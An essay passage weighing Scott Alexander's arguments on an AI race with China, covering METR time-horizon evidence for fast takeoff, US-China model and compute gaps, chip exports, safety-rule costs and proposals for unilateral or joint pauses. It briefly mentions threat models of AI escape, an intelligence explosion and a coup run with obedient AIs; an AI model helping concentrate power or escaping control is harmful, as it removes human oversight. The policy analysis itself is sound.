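Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the findings are strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. For that to happen, better AI must supply more research labour, the labour must speed up research even without more chips, and faster research must improve AI enough to repeat the cycle. A doubling of speed refutes economists who expected compute to block any large gain, but Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later.

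In the simplified equation above, with compute fixed, research doubles in speed when labour rises about sixfold, but it can never go more than four times faster. A measured doubling is therefore consistent with either that ceiling or no ceiling. Alexander's doubt about compute has become weaker since 2023 but has not been refuted.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's estimates of "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. The horizon in METR's original results doubled every four months, or eightfold a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update adds much longer tasks and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially. This is extremely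 fast, but a steady doubling time is not in itself a fast takeoff, in which each doubling would come sooner than the last.

Progress has also been uneven. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cautions that the acceleration since the first reasoning models in 2024 may not extend to work that is hard to check. Choosing what to research next is hard to check, and if people must keep doing it, they will limit the speed of the whole process.

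The evidence makes a takeoff lasting a year or two much easier to believe than it was when Alexander wrote his essay, but it offers little support for one lasting days. It also doesn't show whether a national lead would grow, since a Chinese company could speed up its research in the same way.

### Xi, Biden or Zuckerberg

Alexander argued in 2023 that if somebody does win control of a singularity, it matters surprisingly little who it is, because abundance and safety from revolt would remove the usual reasons for conflict and repression. He also dismissed worries about particular winners. Biden would not overregulate small businesses, because there would not be any, and Zuckerberg could hardly perpetuate racism among people able to change their race or species at will. Some disputes would remain, such as when people may have children, what kinds of simulation they may consent to enter and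 who gets the nearest stars. Alexander was content to leave these to the National People's Congress, the US Constitution or Meta's corporate charter.

He argued that the difference in how well the three would govern is too small to justify a greater risk of extinction. That depends on how bad the worse winner would be. Suppose racing raises America's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and a future controlled by Xi would be 90% as good as one controlled by America. The gain is then worth 20% of 10%, so an extra extinction risk of about two percentage points cancels it. If Xi's future would be only 10% as good, racing would be worth more than 18 points of extra risk.

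That winner could be very bad. A ruler with plenty doesn't have to share it, and people who live on a ruler's generosity have no way to insist if it ends. The disputes that Alexander leaves open are also about basic values, including who may be born and what people may do to their own minds. At present, rulers die or lose power, and their successors can reverse their decisions. A ruler whom nobody could remove might settle such questions permanently. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner warns of a cruder threat, that authoritarians could use superintelligence to conquer the world and enforce total control at home.

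An American victory would not necessarily remove the danger of concentrated power. Davidson, at Forethought, describes how a small group might stage a coup in the United States and use obedient AIs to run the government and the economy. The danger therefore depends partly on who inside the winning country would control the AI, which Alexander does not address when he offers a choice between three familiar leaders.

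Alexander's view seems to have moved towards his critics'. In November 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he wrote that people who grasp what superintelligence could do feel "a natural reluctance to let it fall into the hands of dictators". He added that a lead of one or two years would matter greatly if American models had passed the threshold of superintelligence while China's were still approaching it. However, he accepted the idea of a race for the sake of that essay, so he may have been arguing partly on his opponents' terms.

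That caveat doesn't apply to what Alexander wrote at Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, when he described the likely results of an uncontrolled intelligence explosion as "oligarchy or extinction". Three years earlier, he had been willing to accept rule by one person, provided that person was not a sadist. He can still argue that extinction is much worse than oligarchy, and his original comparison strictly requires only that.

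## Whether slowing down would cost the United States its lead

In his 2023 essay, Alexander questioned what a lead in AI is worth but did not estimate how much of it safety measures would use up. He attempted that estimate in November 2025, accepting for the sake of argument that America was racing China.

### The price of safety rules

At Astral Codex Ten, Alexander divides the race into three layers: compute, the models that companies train with it, and the applications they build on the models. He estimates that America has ten times as much compute as China, and thinks this gives it a lead of one to two years. Models depend mainly on compute, so America leads there too. China's best chance is in applications such as factory robots and drones. He thinks China's government has accepted that it will be a year or two behind on models for about a decade while it learns to make advanced chips.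 Observers call this strategy "fast follow".

The rules he had in mind were California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball. They mostly require the largest AI companies to publish their safety policies, leave whistleblowers alone, test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they could. He estimates the cost as follows:

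1. METR spends perhaps $5 million a year, and Apollo Research, which does similar testing, perhaps $15 million. A company that pays higher salaries might need $25 million for similar work.
2. Training GPT-6 would probably cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so testing would add a thousandth at most.
3. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delay would cost more than the tests themselves. They suggested 1% of training costs in total.
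4. The next round of demands, for outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%.
5. A country that could train a model ten times bigger than China's best could then train one about 9.8 times bigger.

The last figure is 10 divided by 1.02. Alexander treats a tenfold advantage in compute as worth one to two years. If smaller advantages count in proportion to their logarithms, a 2% increase in costs would shorten the lead by three to six days, and a 10% increase would shorten it by two to four weeks.

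He compares this with decisions about chips, using projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

| Policy | American advantage in compute |
|---|---|
| Safety rules that add 2% to training costs | 9.8 times instead of 10 |
| Chip smuggling continues at its usual rate | 10 times instead of 31 |
| Nvidia may sell advanced chips to China | About 2 times instead of 10 to 31 |

The figures for smuggling and sales cover only the compute each country would add in 2026. Their total compute would change more slowly, but the difference in scale is still enormous. Alexander complains that some people who attack safety rules in the name of beating China, such as the White House adviser David Sacks, also want to loosen chip controls.

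Alexander thinks safety rules might even help America. SB 53 makes companies explain how they protect unreleased models from theft, and security that keeps an AI from escaping also keeps spies out. Chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. American caution might strengthen Chinese officials who also favour caution. Modest rules might also prevent a small disaster that would frighten the government into imposing much harsher ones, as happened in aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

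### Krishnan's reply

In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published on Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of these points but rejected the conclusion. His main objection is that a company can't separate compliance from its other work. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but Krishnan says it strains the business out of proportion to its size because other people must wait for its decisions. He concedes that the lawyers may prevent enough trouble to justify the delay. He also suspects that the brilliant 22-year-olds whom AI companies want to hire would dislike more compliance work, though one of his readers replied that most of the strong researchers they knew wanted to build AI carefully.

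Krishnan's second worry is that rules accumulate. Governments kept adding financial regulations after 2008 and aviation security rules after 2001. American states already had separate laws on algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes, training data and chatbots that do not disclose that they are chatbots. Alexander had made a similar complaint about Colorado's anti-discrimination law, which burdens every school or hospital that uses AI to make decisions, but he treated such laws as separate from AI safety.

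Krishnan also doubts that China will stay content to follow. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, believes in superintelligence, and the Communist Party has often moved huge sums quickly once it decided something was strategic. An American plan that relies on Chinese scepticism could fail within a year or two.

To show how much depends on such assumptions, Krishnan lists five uncertainties: the speed of takeoff, the difficulty of alignment, how many companies have powerful AI, how much rules slow them down, and how soon China catches up. With four settings for each, there are 1,024 possible worlds. He asked Claude to assign probabilities to them, which illustrates the problem but isn't evidence about it. His decision tree is more useful. In it, if AI can improve itself and China is close behind, every month matters, and rules that cause real delay are a disaster. If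 progress is gradual, the competition shifts to applications, where legal uncertainty can do the most harm. He considers losing in that world bearable, since it would mean that "we're Europe".

The Facebook example is weak evidence, because Krishnan gives the size of the department but doesn't measure the delay it causes. He is right, however, that delay is the thing to measure. By Alexander's conversion between delay and cost, losing one month does as much damage as raising training costs by 10% to 21%. Alexander's calculation holds for the rules whose costs he estimated, because companies can publish documents and run most tests while other work continues. It is little help in judging a rule that holds a finished model back for two months, or one that requires permission before each training run. Alexander concedes that stricter rules could matter in the 2030s, when China may have solved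 its chip shortage.

### How far behind China is

Measurements since the essay suggest that the American lead in AI models is shorter than Alexander assumed. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, reached a similar figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind, although the tests DeepSeek chose had made the gap look like two months. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a public science test, close to the 96% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its set of tests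 before seeing the results, which makes its figure more credible. DeepSeek admitted to a lag of three to six months, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that the tester Artificial Analysis ranked K3 behind only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. K3 was further behind at hacking. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave models 41 flaws in a web browser's code to exploit. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models managed it 20 times on average.

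Some outlets give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and in October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3%. These percentages shrink whenever both sides approach full marks on a test, so they can't be converted into months. But in late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that the gap might be as long as nine months. A lead of four to nine months, varying with the task and the latest release, fits most of this evidence.

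China's position in compute is much weaker. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. By Alexander's conversion of compute into time, that ratio should give the United States a lead of 10 to 21 months, well above the average gap Epoch measures between the two countries' models.

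Copying probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, and says they collected millions of exchanges. The accusations come from a competitor, but the method is cheap and well known. China needed decades to reproduce stealth aircraft even with stolen designs, whereas anyone can query a commercial model. Krishnan had written that theft did not seem to drive Chinese progress, but he was discussing espionage and stolen models, which distillation does not require.

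### Chip exports

Chinese companies also obtain compute that American law is meant to deny them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s, roughly a third of China's total, though the figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Without those chips, America's advantage would be about eleven to one instead of seven to one. That difference is substantial, but smaller than the fall from 31 to 10 in Alexander's comparison, which counts only one year's new chips.

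Chinese factories can't fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

American export policy therefore matters a great deal, and it moved in the direction Alexander had warned against. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so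 exporting three million would raise the total to about five million. Actual sales may have been far lower, and Ahmed still counted export controls among the main pressures on Chinese companies in November 2026. But chip exports still threaten the American lead far more than SB 53 does, as Alexander argued.

Alexander's estimate of the lead in time is less well supported. If a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of only seven or eight months, a 2% cost matters even less, but a fixed delay matters more. A one-month delay would use up a twenty-fourth to a twelfth of the one to two years he assumed, but a seventh of the average lead Epoch AI measured.

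### Slowing down alone

The US government itself imposed a delay in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", an October 2026 article in Lawfare. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

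Kimi K3 appeared two weeks after Anthropic's models returned, and GPT-5.6 was one of the few models that still ranked above it. The delay evidently did not give China the lead. But it is weak evidence about a longer pause, because it lasted 19 days and kept finished models from customers, which sets developers back much less than stopping the training of new ones.

In 2023, Alexander had examined deliberate pauses in *Pause For Thought*, on Astral Codex Ten, after a debate among people who all considered AI dangerous. None of them defended the Future of Life Institute's six-month pause. Companies would need that long to prepare their next big models anyway. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so progress might resume with a sudden jump, which is harder to handle than steady progress. The most careful companies would also be the most likely to obey.

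He gave more credit to a "surgical pause", in which the leader stops only when it is about to build something dangerous, and for slightly less time than its lead. Researchers would then have the most advanced models to study. If China were two years behind, the West could pause for just under two years and still finish first. A single leading company could do this without anyone else's agreement.

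Alexander admits that nobody may know when danger is close or how large the lead is. Given Epoch AI's range, a planner who relied on the average and paused for six months would lose the lead if the true gap was four months. The risk is smaller to the extent that Chinese companies catch up by copying, since they can't distil a model that nobody has released. But a company that pauses alone must also keep ahead of its American competitors, whose models may be only weeks behind.

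Other participants doubted that a pause would end as planned. Nora Belrose argued that countries outside the pause would effectively limit how long it could last, because as they caught up, governments would come under pressure to lift the restrictions all at once. Matthew Barnett feared instead that a pause might become permanent, as some temporary bans have, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests.

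### Slowing down together

Most campaigners want China to stop too. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten in the spring of 2026, Alexander mocked opponents who ignore this. A supporter proposes a pause that both countries can verify, and an opponent keeps replying that America can't pause alone. The supporter himself raises the better objections, that China might refuse, or agree and cheat. He answers that China has more reason to accept because it is losing, and that inspectors could monitor data centres less intrusively than they have monitored nuclear weapons. "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" he says, quoting the campaign group Pause AI and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both call for an international one.

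Readers called the opponent a straw man, with some justification. One asked at Astral Codex Ten what supporters of a pause would do if China refused, and suspected that many would want to pause anyway. Another pointed out that China could spend the pause building chip factories and end it much closer to catching up with the United States. Alexander had conceded that point in a footnote in November 2025. He wrote that a fair treaty would have to wait five to ten years for China's chip industry to mature, restrict that industry, or compensate the United States in some other way.

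Plan A, the scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in July 2026, restricts the chips of both sides. Its authors recommend it without predicting that it will happen, and they imagine it delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, as the AI Futures Project explains. In Alexander's summary at Astral Codex Ten, the agreement has three parts:

1. The United States and China jointly control the supply of new AI chips. This is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them, nearly all in the two countries or in places that depend on them.
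2. Each country learns where the other's existing chips are. Giant data centres are hard to hide, and sales records help to trace the rest. The authors expect to find 98.5% of chips this way.
3. All chips go to licensed data centres that both sides inspect. The two governments then raise the permitted level of AI capability together.

The plan assumes that China hides the remaining 1.5% and uses it to build the most dangerous military AI it can. The authors calculate that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage that way. The agreement therefore depends on the estimate of what inspectors would miss, rather than on trust.

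Alexander applies the 98.5% both to the world's chips and to China's alone, but these are different measures. A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the plan as estimating, with 80% confidence, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the *world's* AI compute without being detected. If China still had about a tenth of the world's compute, 1.4% of the world's total would be 14% of China's own. The plan says its authors disagreed about secret projects and remain very unsure. It also says that such projects become much more dangerous if the agreement begins late, when AI is already doing most AI research.

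Parties other than China could also cheat. One of Alexander's readers expected an American military or intelligence agency to break the agreement in secret, regardless of what Congress had ratified. Another critic, replying to the AI Futures Project, argued that controlling chips won't be enough if somebody discovers a way to train powerful AI on modest hardware. Alexander treats this possibility as a reason to limit the agreement to a few decades at most.

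He considers the collapse of an agreement the greatest danger of moving too slowly. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades but have now expired, and the 2015 agreement with Iran barely survived two years. Davidson warns that Plan A could make a collapse worse by piling up "dry tinder". The two countries would keep building data centres while holding back research on better methods, so if the agreement failed, they could immediately use a huge stock of chips for that research. Because of this risk, Plan A suggests studying a version that limits chips and lets methods improve.

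In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz discusses whether either government would sign. Some critics think China would accept equality with America but never permanent inferiority, while America would insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz grants that there may be no terms both would accept, but notes that governments have often signed agreements that looked impossible until a crisis. Alexander argues that China would sign because it is losing and would welcome "an enforced tie". Plan A therefore deliberately gives up the United States' lead. In return, America no longer has to fear coming second. That is a good trade if the lead is seven months and fragile, but it would be much harder to win support for if America's advantage in compute keeps growing.

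The technologist Ramez Naam objects that the controls would be "profoundly authoritarian", whatever their authors intend. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that their direct effect would probably be to raise the price of AI chips by a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. His reply answers objections about cost better than objections about power, since two governments would decide how capable everyone's AI may become.

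Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, thinks most of these disputes stem from disagreement about whether superintelligence is near. He proposes that both camps should agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them more open to a slowdown. Sceptics could accept this because they don't expect the signs to appear. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep to the agreement, because AI developers have already rushed past several supposed red lines.
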